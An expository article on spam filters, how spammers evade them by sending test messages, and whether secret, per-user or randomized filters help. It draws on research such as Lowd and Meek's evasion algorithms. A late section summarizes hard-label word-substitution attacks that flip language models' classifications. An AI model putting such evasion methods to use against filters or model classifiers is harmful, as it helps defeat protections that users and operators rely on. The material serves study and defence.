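# Randomized, secret and per-user spam filters as defences against spammers who test their mail

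## Spam filters, their decision boundary and the spammer's test message

A spam filter is a program that separates unsolicited bulk email from the mail people want. It can run at a mail provider, on a company's server or on a user's own machine, and it either delivers or blocks each incoming message. Blocking can mean deleting the message, moving it to a junk folder or adding a warning label. If a filter judges messages by their content, a spammer can open an account behind it, send himself a draft, see whether it is blocked, and change the wording until it reaches the inbox. Secret, per-user and randomized filters are three ways of making that test less useful to him.

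### How a filter scores a message

Most content filters learn from examples of spam and legitimate mail. A learning program works out which features are typical of each. A feature is any property that software can check, such as a word, a phrase, or whether the message was sent in the middle of the night. *Obfuscation of spam filter* (Goodman, Rounthwaite and Platt, 2009), a Microsoft patent, describes the design that many filters share. Each feature has a weight, and the filter adds up the weights of the features it finds in a message and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. A filter of this kind is called a linear filter.

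Suppose a filter has five features, each of them a word. "Pills" has a weight of +3.0, "free" +1.6, "click" +1.0, "invoice" −0.4 and "meeting" −0.8. The filter counts each word at most once and blocks any message that scores 5 or more.

| Words in the message | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| pills, free, click | 5.6 | blocked |
| pills, free, click, invoice | 5.2 | blocked |
| pills, free, click, meeting | 4.8 | delivered |
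| pills, free, click, invoice, meeting | 4.4 | delivered |
| pills, free | 4.6 | delivered |

A filter's decision boundary is the line between the messages it blocks and those it delivers. Five words, each present or absent, make 32 possible messages, and this filter blocks only the two in the first two rows. Real filters have far more features, but the arithmetic is the same. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained theirs on half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and ended with just under 290,000 features.

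The table shows both ways a spammer can get a message across the boundary. Paul Graham describes them in *So Far, So Good* (2003) as adding more good tokens (words or similar scraps of text) or using fewer bad ones. "Meeting" is a good token because it is typical of legitimate mail, and the spammer loses almost nothing by adding it. Dropping "click" also works, but he presumably included the word because he wants people to click.

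The weights need not be arbitrary. Naive Bayes, which Lowd and Meek call the most popular kind of spam filter, derives them from word counts. It estimates how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, then makes the "naive" assumption that, within each class, words occur independently of one another. The odds that a message is spam are then a product of ratios, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

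log [P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The first term on the right is a constant that reflects how much of all mail is spam. Every other term is the weight of one word. With natural logarithms, a weight of +3.0 for "pills" means that the word is about twenty times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and −0.8 for "meeting" means that it is a little under half as common. If spam and legitimate mail arrive in equal amounts, the constant is zero, and a threshold of 5 tells the filter to block only when the odds of spam reach about 148 to 1. (Absent words contribute small terms too, which the example leaves out.)

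Other learning methods, such as maximum entropy, which Lowd and Meek also tested, choose the weights differently but still add them up. Some filters pass the total through a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−score), to get a number between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. This keeps messages in the same order, so the boundary stays the same when the threshold is converted too. For example, blocking at a score of 5 is the same as blocking at a probability of about 0.993.

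SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, also computes a linear score, but in a different way. According to *Adjusting Rule Scores*, a page of the project's wiki, the program runs a list of tests on each message, adds the scores of the rules that match, and declares the message spam if the total equals or exceeds a required score, 5.0 by default. In the published rule list for version 3.3, with all components switched on, talk of a replica watch scores 3.775 and a money-back guarantee 1.232, for a total of 5.007, just enough to count as spam. The list also includes negative scores, such as −1.0 for mail that has passed only through trusted servers and −2.2 for a sender that an accreditation service vouches for. A spammer can't earn either of these by adding words. Because a single rule can test for a complicated pattern, SpamAssassin is linear in its rules but not in the words themselves.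 It also contains a naive Bayes filter, whose result enters the sum as one more rule.

### Two kinds of error

A false positive is legitimate mail that the filter blocks, and a false negative is spam that it delivers. Lowd and Meek measure both as rates, the share of legitimate mail blocked and the share of spam delivered. According to Graham's *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Pantel and Lin's early naive Bayes filter from 1998 caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives, so its false negative rate was 8%.

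Lowering the threshold blocks more spam but also more real mail. If the example filter blocked at 4.5 instead of 5, it would catch the spam with "meeting" in it, which scores 4.8, but also a pharmacist's note to a customer containing "pills" and "free", which scores 4.6. Operators tend to prefer higher thresholds, because people mind losing real mail more than having to delete some spam. The developers of SpamAssassin call its default of 5.0 "quite aggressive", suitable for a single user, and advise internet providers to set 8 or 10. They recommend against deleting suspected spam automatically, but advise anyone who insists on it to start at 15 or higher.

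This leniency helps the spammer. If the example threshold rises to 5.5, the blocked spam, which scores 5.6, is only 0.1 above it, and "invoice" alone is now enough to get it through. Lowd and Meek saw this effect when they briefly lowered the false positive rate from 10% to 5%, which made the filters easier to beat. They concede that 10% may sound excessive and attribute it partly to users who had mislabelled their mail.

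What counts as an error also varies between recipients. SpamAssassin's wiki advises medical organizations to lower the scores of drug-related rules, and mortgage brokers to lower those of rules about mortgages and debt. There is therefore reason to adjust a filter to its user even when no spammer is testing it.

### Queries, oracles and the value of one passing message

A spammer usually cannot see the weights of somebody else's filter, but he can often get its verdicts. Each test message he sends to learn whether the filter blocks or delivers it is a query. In computer science, a system that answers queries without showing its workings is called an oracle. The spammer's oracle can be a seed mailbox, which is an account he controls at the provider he wants to reach, or, for an open-source filter, a copy on his own computer. Goodman and colleagues noted that some internet services even offered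 to run a message through specific filters and return the verdicts.

The spammer gets a message past the example filter in three queries, without learning any of the filter's weights. He first sends his three-word draft, which doesn't arrive. He adds "invoice" and the message still doesn't arrive, so he can't tell whether the word has no effect or too little. He then replaces "invoice" with "meeting", and the message arrives.

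Some oracles reveal more than a verdict. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, Biggio and Roli distinguish between feedback that gives labels and feedback that gives confidence scores. With scores, the spammer would have seen 5.6 fall to 5.2 and learned the weight of "invoice" from one test. SpamAssassin can provide this feedback because it writes the total score, the required score and the names of the matching rules into the message header.

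Lowd and Meek measured how much a spammer gains by querying the filter. In their passive attacks, he sends no queries and uses public sources, such as news articles and old discussion groups, to guess which words will make spam look legitimate. The best of these word lists got half of the blocked spam past either filter with 150 added words or fewer. In the active attacks, where he can query the filter, 30 words were enough. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, apparently because so much spam already contained random words. Lowd and Meek add that active attacks are not always possible, since the attacker needs a user's access to the filter.

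Testing is worthwhile for a spammer because, if a provider runs one fixed filter for all its users, a message that gets past the content filter to his test account will get past it to every other account too. Goodman and colleagues point out that he can then send it to "potentially millions of people" until someone changes the filter. *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam Filters* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) repeats an estimate that a response rate of 0.001% could bring a spammer $25,000 on a $50 product. If the whole price is profit, that means 500 buyers out of 50 million messages. The estimate illustrates the scale and is not a measured income. On the same terms, a million copies of the 5.6 message would earn nothing, while a million copies with "meeting" added, which took two further test messages to find, would earn about $500.

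### Three defences and their origin

A secret filter keeps its rules and weights from the public, so a spammer has only its verdicts to work from. A per-user filter gives each recipient different weights. If "meeting" counts −0.8 for the spammer's test account and −0.2 for the intended recipient, the message that scored 4.8 in the test scores 5.4 for the recipient, and the filter blocks it. A randomized filter makes the verdict depend partly on chance, by adding a random number to the score or by picking one of several filters for each message. Adding a random +0.3, for example, would raise the 4.8 message to 5.1.

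The idea of deliberately blurring the decision boundary is about as old as the popularity of learning filters. Microsoft filed the patent application by Goodman and colleagues on 20 June 2003. It proposed random changes to the score that could depend on the time, the recipient or the content of the message, or using several filters instead. It therefore already covered both randomized and per-recipient verdicts. The European Patent Office published the text as *Obfuscation of a spam filter* (2004) in December of that year, and the United States granted the patent in April 2009.

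Graham was among those in 2003 who thought filters did not need the help. In August he reported that spammers had begun to write mail specifically to get past Bayesian filters, but that the tricks were not working so far and his own filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. That rate describes one filter against the spam then in circulation. The Microsoft application addressed a spammer with a test account on the same filter, who is harder to stop.

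Biggio and Roli date the research field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and shortly afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few careful changes to a spam message could trick a linear filter. In March 2006, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues included secrecy and randomization in a general catalogue of defences for learning systems in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* Their main example was a network intrusion detector, and spam filters were a second. They argued for randomization mainly against an attacker who feeds a system bad training data to shift its boundary past one chosen message. The attacker has to do more work if the boundary's position is partly random and his feedback is imperfect. Their summary also lists randomization and what they call information hiding as defences against an attacker who probes for a way through.

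Barreno and colleagues described all of this as speculative. They warned that randomization would raise the system's ordinary error rate, and they left open the question of how much to use. As a precedent, they pointed to a 1998 study of digital watermarks in images, where randomizing the detector's threshold raised the number of probes an attacker needed to remove the mark. Biggio, Fumera and Roli, in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, later complained that the strategies proposed for making classifiers harder to evade rested only on qualitative and intuitive arguments.

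### Where the positions part

The protection a secret filter gives depends largely on how many test messages a spammer can send. If test accounts are free and nobody notices them, he can send thousands, and secrecy only slows him down. If accounts are expensive, or a run of near-identical drafts reveals what he is doing, he may be limited to a few dozen. Barreno and colleagues thought a sudden cluster of messages near the decision boundary might expose systematic probing, though they expected attackers to adapt to that too.

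If the filter draws a new random number for every message, a spammer can send the same draft a hundred times and estimate its score from how often it arrives. If the number instead depends only on the recipient, or on the hour, he learns nothing new by resending the draft to the same mailbox within the hour. But a draft that gets through once will then get through every time until the hour or the recipient changes.

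Giving people different filters helps only if the filters differ in which spam they let through. Most of them learn from similar mail, and the word "meeting" probably makes a message look more legitimate to nearly all of them. Biggio and Roli describe attackers who train a substitute filter on their own data, write messages that get past it, and then try them on the real target. The case for per-user filters, and for choosing among several filters at random, depends largely on how often such messages also get past the target.

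The remaining dispute is about how much each defence harms legitimate mail. A randomized filter that blocks spam scoring 4.8 will also block some real mail with the same score. If the rules are secret, an honest sender has to guess why his newsletter was blocked. A per-user filter can learn only from that person's mail, and Lowd and Meek trained a single filter for all their Hotmail users because each user had labelled relatively few messages.

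## The case that a fixed filter can be learned from its answers

Secret, per-user and randomized filters all address the same weakness. If a linear filter never changes, a spammer who sends it enough test messages can find one that gets through and differs little from the message he wanted to send. Lowd and Meek (2005) proved this in *Adversarial Learning* and then tested the attack on filters trained on real mail. Dalvi and colleagues had earlier assumed that the attacker knows the filter perfectly, which Lowd and Meek thought unrealistic. They assumed instead that the spammer knows which features the filter uses but none of the weights, and has to learn about those by testing.

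### What the spammer is looking for

The spammer starts from the message that makes the best sales pitch. Every change to it costs him something, because the altered message sells less well. Lowd and Meek write the cost of a message x as

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − bᵢ|

where xᵢ is the value of feature i in the message, bᵢ is its value in the ideal sales pitch, and aᵢ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. Removing the product's name would cost more than removing most other words. If every aᵢ is 1, the cost function is uniform, and the cost of a message is simply the number of words the spammer has added or removed.

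The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that the filter delivers. The filter in the earlier example blocks any message that scores 5 or more, so it blocks a spammer's ideal text, "pills, free, click", which scores 5.6. Under a uniform cost function, the spammer's minimal adversarial cost is 1, because adding "meeting" brings the score below 5.

Lowd and Meek call the search for such a message adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. The spammer starts with one blocked message and one delivered message, for which he can use his own draft and any ordinary letter. A family of filters is ACRE k-learnable if some algorithm always finds a delivered message whose cost is at most k times the minimum. The number of queries may grow only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the numbers that describe the filter and the two starting messages.

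This is a more modest aim than learning the whole filter, because the spammer needs only one message that gets through and still serves his purpose well. Even so, some filters would defeat him. Lowd and Meek imagine one that delivers only two exact messages and blocks everything else. A spammer who has the one that suits him less can find the other only by luck or by trying an exponential number of possibilities. No mail provider could run such a filter. A rule that blocks mail only when certain words are present and certain others absent is much easier to learn. The spammer takes a blocked message, tests it with each word added or removed in turn, and knows the whole rule after one query per word.

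### Features that can take any value

Lowd and Meek's first algorithm is for features that vary continuously, such as the proportion of capital letters. The spammer changes the features of his blocked draft one at a time to match the delivered letter, until the verdict changes. The last feature he changed must have a nonzero weight. The messages just before and just after that change differ only in that feature, so they also show whether more of it makes a message look more or less like spam. Lowd and Meek call this pair a sign witness. Finding one takes at most as many queries as there are features.

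He then tests a message halfway between the two, keeps the half in which the verdict changes, and repeats this until he has a delivered message almost on the boundary. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no verdict, so he can call this feature's weight 1. Moving the feature back by one unit then gives him a message about one unit below the threshold.

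From there he measures every other feature by a line search. He changes the feature by increasing amounts until the verdict flips, then narrows down the exact point where it does. If the verdict flips after a change of 2.5 units, the weight is 1/2.5, or 0.4. If even a very large change makes no difference, he treats the weight as zero.

Once he knows the weights, the spammer needs to change only one feature, the one with the most weight per unit of cost. Suppose the example filter accepted fractions of a word and all words cost the same. To bring the score from 5.6 to below 5, he would need slightly more than 0.75 units of "meeting" or slightly more than 1.5 units of "invoice". Any mixture of the two costs more than "meeting" alone, because score and cost are both plain sums. He finds how far to change the feature with a final line search, starting from the draft.

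How close the spammer gets to the lowest-cost evasion depends on how accurately he measures. Lowd and Meek write ε for the excess cost he will accept, as a fraction of the minimum, and they keep both the weights and the last line search within a factor of 1 + ε/4. The combined error is at most (1 + ε/4)², which is less than 1 + ε whenever ε is below 8, so linear filters with smooth features are ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable. A spammer who wants to come within 10% of the lowest-cost evasion sets ε to 0.1. Greater precision takes few extra queries, since each one halves the interval he is searching.

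### Words that are present or absent

Many spam filters register only whether a word is present, and a spammer cannot add part of a word. This makes the filter much harder to learn. Lowd and Meek proved that it is NP-complete to determine whether a given feature can ever change a verdict, so no known method is fast in every case.

Their proof relies on the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a given total. Suppose a filter has a threshold of 100.5 and gives every word a whole-number weight, except for one word with a weight of 0.5. That word matters only in a message whose other words score exactly 100. At 99 the filter delivers the message with or without it, and at 101 it blocks the message either way. Finding out whether the word ever matters therefore requires finding out whether some of the other weights add up to exactly 100, which is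 hard even for someone who can read all the weights.

The spammer can ignore the problem, because a word that matters only in one contrived combination is useless to him. Lowd and Meek's second algorithm starts from the delivered letter, which it treats as the ideal spam plus a list of changes. It undoes the changes one at a time, keeping each reversal if the message still arrives. It then tries to replace any two remaining changes with a single new one. It stops when neither step works any more.

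Suppose the delivered letter contains only "invoice" and "meeting". It differs from the spammer's ideal text by five words, three missing and two added. He puts back "pills", "free" and "click" one at a time, which raises the message's score to 1.8, 3.4 and then 4.4, and it still arrives each time. He takes out "invoice", which raises the score to 4.8, and it still arrives. When he also takes out "meeting", the score returns to 5.6 and the filter blocks the message, so he keeps "meeting". After five queries, he has a message that gets through with the fewest possible changes to his ideal text, one added word.

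The result depends on the order of his changes, though. If he had started by removing the two good words, he would have ended with "pills" and "free" but no "click". That is also a single change, so a uniform cost function rates it just as highly, but a spammer who wants clicks would rate it lower.

The swap helps when no single change can be undone. If the filter had a sixth word, "regards", with a weight of −0.3, a spammer who added "invoice" and "regards" would have a message that scores 4.9. He couldn't drop either word without the message being blocked, but he could replace both with "meeting".

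Lowd and Meek proved that the algorithm never stops at more than twice the minimum cost. Let R be the reduction in score that the draft needs, and suppose the minimum-cost evasion makes m changes. Together they achieve R, so the best of them achieves at least R/m. Suppose the algorithm stopped with more than 2m changes. Group 2m of them into m pairs, which leaves at least one change over. If every pair achieved at least R/m, the pairs would be enough to evade the filter, and the algorithm would already have undone the leftover change. So at least one pair achieves less than R/m, and the best change from the minimum-cost evasion could replace both changes in that pair. The algorithm tries every such replacement, so it would not have stopped. The full proof also covers changes that the two lists have in common. Linear filters with present-or-absent features are therefore ACRE 2-learnable, but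 only under a uniform cost function.

### The trial on Hotmail messages

Lowd and Meek tested the second algorithm on a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, both trained on the Hotmail messages described earlier. The filters had almost 290,000 features, but the simulated spammer could use only those on one of three lists: 23,000 English dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training mail, or 1,000 random English words that the filter used. In each run he had one spam message and one legitimate message, and every word he added or removed counted equally. Lowd and Meek made 1,000 runs for each combination of filter and word list.

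They sped up the algorithm in two ways. It skipped changes that had already failed, and it tested only about as many pairs as there were changes, instead of every possible pair as in the original version.

| Filter and word list | Median words changed | Median cost relative to the minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
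| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes, random words | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy, common words | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Maximum entropy, random words | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The spammer typically needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum in every setting. His worst result took 50% more, and the proven limit is 100% more. The short word lists reduced the median number of queries to about a tenth and added only a few words to the message. Lowd and Meek say the filters differed because the maximum entropy filter had more large weights, so fewer changes were enough to get a message through.

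The table's medians leave out the runs in which the spammer could not find a single word that changed the verdict. This happened in 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs. He could change only the body of the message at this stage, and other features, such as those from the headers, sometimes decided the verdict by themselves. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could adjust the subject line or start from another pair of messages.

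The query counts are also large for a single message. Lowd and Meek aimed for algorithms that were easy to analyse, and expected that knowledge of spam would reduce the number of queries. They tested this in the companion study of good words.

### Good word lists

A spammer who finds words that work for one message can usually add them to the next. In the good word study, Lowd and Meek therefore measured how many test messages a spammer needs to build a reusable list. They scaled each filter's weights so that adding words whose weights total −1 gets half of the currently blocked spam through.

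Without queries, the spammer's best method was to pick words that are common in ordinary English and rare in spam. Picking words that are merely common worked badly and in most cases took more than a thousand words. Reuters news articles gave the best list against naive Bayes and the worst against maximum entropy, and a list from 1992 discussion groups did the reverse. A spammer who can't test his mail has no way of telling which list suits the filter.

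A spammer who can query the filter first finds a barely blocked message and a barely delivered one that differ by a single word. He adds each dictionary word to the barely blocked message, and any word that gets it delivered is a good word. Lowd and Meek call this the First-N attack. In their Best-N attack, he also ranks the good words by strength. He adds a spammy word to the barely blocked message, checks which good words still outweigh it, and repeats the test with other spammy words until only the strongest good words are left.

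| Attack | Words needed, naive Bayes | Queries | Words needed, maximum entropy | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best list without queries | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First-N | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best-N | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

A few thousand queries halve the list of good words needed against naive Bayes and cut it to about a seventh against maximum entropy. Over 60% of the First-N attacks found 100 good words in fewer than 1,000 queries. Finding the best words takes 16 to 20 times as many queries and roughly halves the list again. Whether the extra queries are worth it depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million past a filter, but 10,000 possibly too many if the filter guards only 1,000 accounts.

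The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes but easier to beat with queries. At the same false positive rate, it let through 31% less spam, but its strongest good word had a scaled weight of −0.63, against −0.13 for naive Bayes. Retraining it with a stronger penalty on large weights made the spammer need 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

The only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective was frequent retraining. They took spam from a test set and added random words from a list of 1,000 good words until each message got through, giving up after 100 words. Naive Bayes blocked 63% less spam when the words came from the First-N list and 87% less when they came from the Best-N list. Maximum entropy blocked over 99% less with either list. They then disguised the spam among 5,000 test-set messages in this way, added all 5,000 to the training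 data with extra weight, and tested the retrained filters on other messages. Both filters recovered almost completely, blocking at worst 0.15% less spam under attack than the originals had blocked without an attack.

This result may be weaker in practice, because Lowd and Meek chose the extra weight by looking at performance on the test data. The word lists also came from queries to the old filters, but a spammer can query the new one. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter can retrain faster than spammers find new words.

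### Evasion without learning the boundary

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result well beyond linear filters. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A classifier is convex-inducing if either the messages it blocks or the messages it delivers form a convex set. For a linear filter, both sets are convex. Convex-inducing classifiers also include detectors that block everything outside a sphere around normal behaviour, and filters that block a message only if it fails several linear tests at once.

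Their method for a convex blocked set searches for a low-cost evasion without estimating any weights. The spammer picks a cost, say 32, and considers all messages that he can reach from his ideal text at that cost or less. Because the cost is a sum over features, the corners of this region are the messages that change only one feature, raising or lowering it until the cost reaches 32. If the filter blocks every corner, convexity guarantees that it also blocks everything between them, so any evasion must cost more than 32, and the spammer repeats the test at a higher cost. If the filter delivers one, he has an evasion at 32 and repeats the test at a lower cost.

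For example, suppose there are 1,000 features and the spammer knows that the minimum cost of evasion is between 1 and 1,024. Seven rounds bring him within 10% of it. Each round tests at most 2,000 corners, with one query per corner, so he needs at most 14,000 queries. For a linear filter he can skip up to half of the corners. Nelson and colleagues also give a version that needs fewer queries when the required precision is high. They prove that if the spammer knows only that the blocked set is convex, no method can guarantee an evasion near the minimum cost with fewer queries than there are features.

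Reconstructing the whole boundary of a general convex set can take exponentially many queries in the number of features. Evading the filter is therefore much easier than learning it, so a filter that is hard to copy may still be easy to evade.

"Efficient" here means only that the number of queries is polynomial, which can still be too many in practice. When the set of delivered messages is convex, the best method that Nelson and colleagues give takes a number of queries on the order of the fifth power of the number of features. For 1,000 features that is 10¹⁵ queries, leaving aside constant and logarithmic factors. The number also depends on how the change to a message is measured. A count of changed words is a sum of changes. If the measure were instead the straight-line distance between messages, 100 features and a tolerance of 10% would require at least about 10³⁷ queries in the worst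 case when the blocked set is convex.

The proofs also apply only to features that vary smoothly. According to *Classifier Evasion*, by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, the only result known at the time for filters outside the convex-inducing family was Lowd and Meek's factor of 2 for linear filters with present-or-absent features.

### Attacks on newer classifiers

Many current text classifiers are neural networks, for which these guarantees do not hold. The theory has advanced slowly. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) covers Lowd and Meek's attack on linear models and extends it to support vector machines with polynomial kernels, which become linear after a feature transformation that the attacker can compute. The extension does not work for the more common radial basis function kernels. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026)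 notes that the number of queries needed for a complete extraction is still unknown for many kinds of model.

In practice, attacks have worked without guarantees. Researchers call an attack "hard-label" if the attacker sees only the verdict, as a spammer with a test mailbox does. In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) present a hard-label attack limited to 100 queries per text. Their program replaces random words to find a small group whose presence keeps the verdict from changing, then replaces the words in that group with synonyms. They tested it on older neural networks and on small versions of the language models Qwen and Gemma, and report a higher success rate and fewer queries than earlier hard-label attacks.

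A limit of 100 queries is far below the 9,000 of Lowd and Meek's best setting, but the two tasks differ. Liang and colleagues count how many texts they can get misclassified within the limit, and their program gives up early on texts that look too stable. A spammer with several drafts could do the same and keep whichever gets through, so this may be closer to his situation than a search for the smallest possible change. But their texts were mostly reviews and questions, and a review classifier has no training data written to evade it and no sender to examine.

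Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, start, as Lowd and Meek did, from a text that already gets the verdict they want. They produce it by replacing words at random until the verdict flips, then work back towards the original text. Their program counts how often each word position figured in successful versions and uses the counts, together with measures of meaning and fluency, to discard poor candidates before querying the model. They report better results than earlier hard-label attacks on six language models, including GPT-4o. They limit queries because queries cost money and many similar inputs may expose the attacker.

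*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) cites earlier research in which adding or substituting words greatly reduced the accuracy of email filters, but disguising the spelling of words had little effect.

### The assumptions behind the proofs

Lowd and Meek assume that the spammer knows which features the filter uses, but their own experiment suggests that he needs to know far fewer, since 1,000 random words out of 290,000 features were enough for a typical run. Features he can't change are a more serious obstacle. Nelson and colleagues remove them from the search, which works as long as the remaining features can change the verdict. If a poor sender reputation alone puts the message over the threshold, no change of wording will help, and the runs that never got started show that similar failures happen.

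A spammer who sees scores needs even less effort. *Classifier Evasion* points out that he can recover a linear filter with one more query than the number of features, which is 1,001 queries for a list of 1,000 words if the rest of the message is held constant.

The proofs also assume that the spammer can test any combination of features, but some combinations cannot occur in a real email. If a filter has one feature for "click" and another for "click here", no message can contain the phrase without the word. Nelson and colleagues call the problem of working back from features to a real message generally difficult. It is easiest for good words, because a spammer can just add them to a message, and that may be why those attacks work so well. A line search along an arbitrary feature is harder to carry out with real messages.

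The attacks also assume that the filter stays the same throughout. An attack of 9,000 queries takes time, and the shortcuts that keep the number so low depend on old answers remaining true. Lowd and Meek's program never retries a change that failed, and the method of Nelson and colleagues permanently drops directions that earlier answers have ruled out. If the provider retrains the filter halfway through, the spammer may have discarded the words that would now work, and would have to start again or accept a worse result. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge of the current filter would help against a later one.

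Retraining on the test messages is also risky. Nelson and colleagues note that if the filter learns to treat everything the spammer sends as spam, the spammer can make it block legitimate mail by sending it harmless text.

Finally, the algorithms depend on every answer being true. One false verdict in a binary search sends the spammer into the wrong half of the interval, and none of the algorithms has a step to detect this. Lowd and Meek expected that the spammer could repeat tests and average the answers, at least if the errors were random and independent, but they listed noisy filters among their open questions. Five years later, Nelson and colleagues still did not know whether randomized filters provably take more queries to evade.

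## The case for keeping the rules secret

In the attacks described so far, the spammer has to send test messages only because he can't see the filter's weights. If the provider published the weights of the example filter, the spammer could see that "meeting" counts −0.8, calculate that adding it would bring his draft's score to 4.8, and send the message to everyone without testing it. With the weights hidden, Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer needed thousands of queries to build a list of good words.

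Secrecy also determines where spammers can test their mail. A spammer with a copy of the filter can try a million drafts on his own computer without anyone knowing. If the only copy runs at the provider, he has to open accounts there and send his drafts through the provider's servers, where someone may notice him. Even temporary secrecy is enough if discovering the rules costs more than the mailing would earn, or takes longer than the provider needs to retrain the filter.

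Some spammers never test their mail, and a secret filter works best against them. Lowd and Meek found that, to get past a filter, these spammers have to add far more good words (words typical of legitimate mail) than spammers who test.

### What a provider can hide

A provider can withhold the numerical score, the weights, the training mail, the features and the code, which differ in how useful they are to a spammer.

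The score is the easiest to withhold, since the recipient needs only the verdict. A spammer who sees scores can learn every weight in the example filter with six test messages. If he sees only verdicts, he can send all 32 possible messages and still not find out that "invoice" has any weight, because no verdict depends on it. Adding the word lowers his draft's score from 5.6 to 5.2, which the filter still blocks, and every other combination scores below 5. If the provider later raised the threshold to 5.5, adding "invoice" would get his draft through, but he would already have dismissed the word as useless.

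A filter can leak information through more than its verdicts, though. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) describes attackers who also learn from an intrusion detector's response time and resource use. If a mail filter held doubtful messages back for a second check, a spammer could recognise them by their late arrival.

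Hiding the weights leaves the spammer guessing which words help him and how much. But the weights stay secret only if the mail used to train the filter does. A naive Bayes filter calculates its weights from word counts, so anyone who has the same messages and knows the method can reproduce them. Large providers already keep this mail secret because they have to protect their users' privacy. Still, the spammer can approximate the weights using similar messages. He has plenty of spam and can find ordinary correspondence in public archives, and the more mail both sides have, the closer his weights will come to the provider's.

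Hidden features can cause a filter to block a mailing even after the spammer's test message gets through. Suppose the example filter also adds 0.5 to any message sent between midnight and five in the morning. The spammer tests his draft with "meeting" in the afternoon, and it arrives with a score of 4.8. He sends the full mailing at night, when it scores 5.3, and the filter blocks all of it. Because the rules are secret, he doesn't know which circumstances his tests need to reproduce.

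Hiding the code gives the least protection. A spammer who had the code would know whether the filter adds up weights or uses a neural network, and whether a repeated word counts twice, but the hard-label attacks described earlier work without that information. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) likewise reports evading network intrusion detectors with minimal interaction and without access to their workings. Code is also hard to keep secret once customers run it on their own machines.

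### Posted rules and downloaded rules

The best-known evidence that secrecy matters in practice comes from the open-source project SpamAssassin. In *Rules Project*, a page of its wiki, Wilton and Mason discuss whether volunteers should develop new rules in public. Loren Wilton had noticed that discussing a rule on the project's mailing lists, even in some detail, had no visible effect on how much spam it caught. But once somebody posted the text of the rule to the users' list, it lost about 80% of its effectiveness, usually within about 16 hours, and was practically useless within a week. Some rules recovered a little after a few months, and in rare cases posting did no harm.

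Yet anyone could download SpamAssassin's own rules and those in SARE, a separate public collection, and these kept working. Wilton found the difference "moderately strange" and offered no firm explanation. One possibility is that spammers read mailing lists but don't bother to search through long rule files. They can learn from a newly posted rule which part of their current mailing somebody has just recognised. Wilton hoped that the average writer of spamware would find the project's version-control system too awkward to follow. If so, making a rule tedious to find may be enough to protect it.

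Wilton is an experienced observer, but he published no data. He doesn't list the rules, their hit rates or how he measured the decline, which could have other causes. People tend to post a rule while a spam campaign is at its height, and campaigns end on their own. The rules in the download files may also have been sturdier, since they had lasted long enough to get there. Wilton saw no such decline in rules that people discussed without posting. This counts somewhat against the explanation that the campaigns ended on their own, because those rules presumably concerned current spam too.

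Justin Mason, one of the project's developers, agreed that there was a problem but thought an open-source project could only respond by publishing new rules faster. Even so, he wrote that in the antispam field "secrecy can go a long way", and he would have kept secret any information needed to convict a spammer. He said there were other techniques besides faster updates but declined to discuss them on the wiki.

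### Kerckhoffs's principle and the search for a key

Security engineers have long distrusted secret designs. *Kerckhoffs' Principle for Intrusion Detection* (Mrdovic and Perunicic, 2008) traces the objection to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a cipher's design should not require secrecy and that its users should not suffer if an enemy obtains it. Claude Shannon later advised designers to assume that "the enemy knows the system being used". Everything about a system designed this way can be public except its key.

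The principle rests on how hard it is to recover from a leak. Someone who loses a door key can change the lock and keep the door, but a volunteer whose SpamAssassin rule has stopped working must think of a new one, and a provider whose code has leaked may need months to write another filter. By that standard, a secret is worth relying on only if its owner can replace it easily.

A defender of secret filters can accept this and reply that a filter can have a key too. The provider publishes the method, keeps the weights or a randomly chosen subset of the features secret, and changes them whenever they leak.

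A filter's weights make a poor secret key because a provider that retrains overnight on similar mail will get similar weights. If the weight of "meeting" moves from −0.8 to −0.7, the spammer's message scores 4.9 instead of 4.8 and still arrives. Retraining helped in Lowd and Meek's experiment because they added the disguised spam to the training data, which a provider does not do if it retrains only to change the key.

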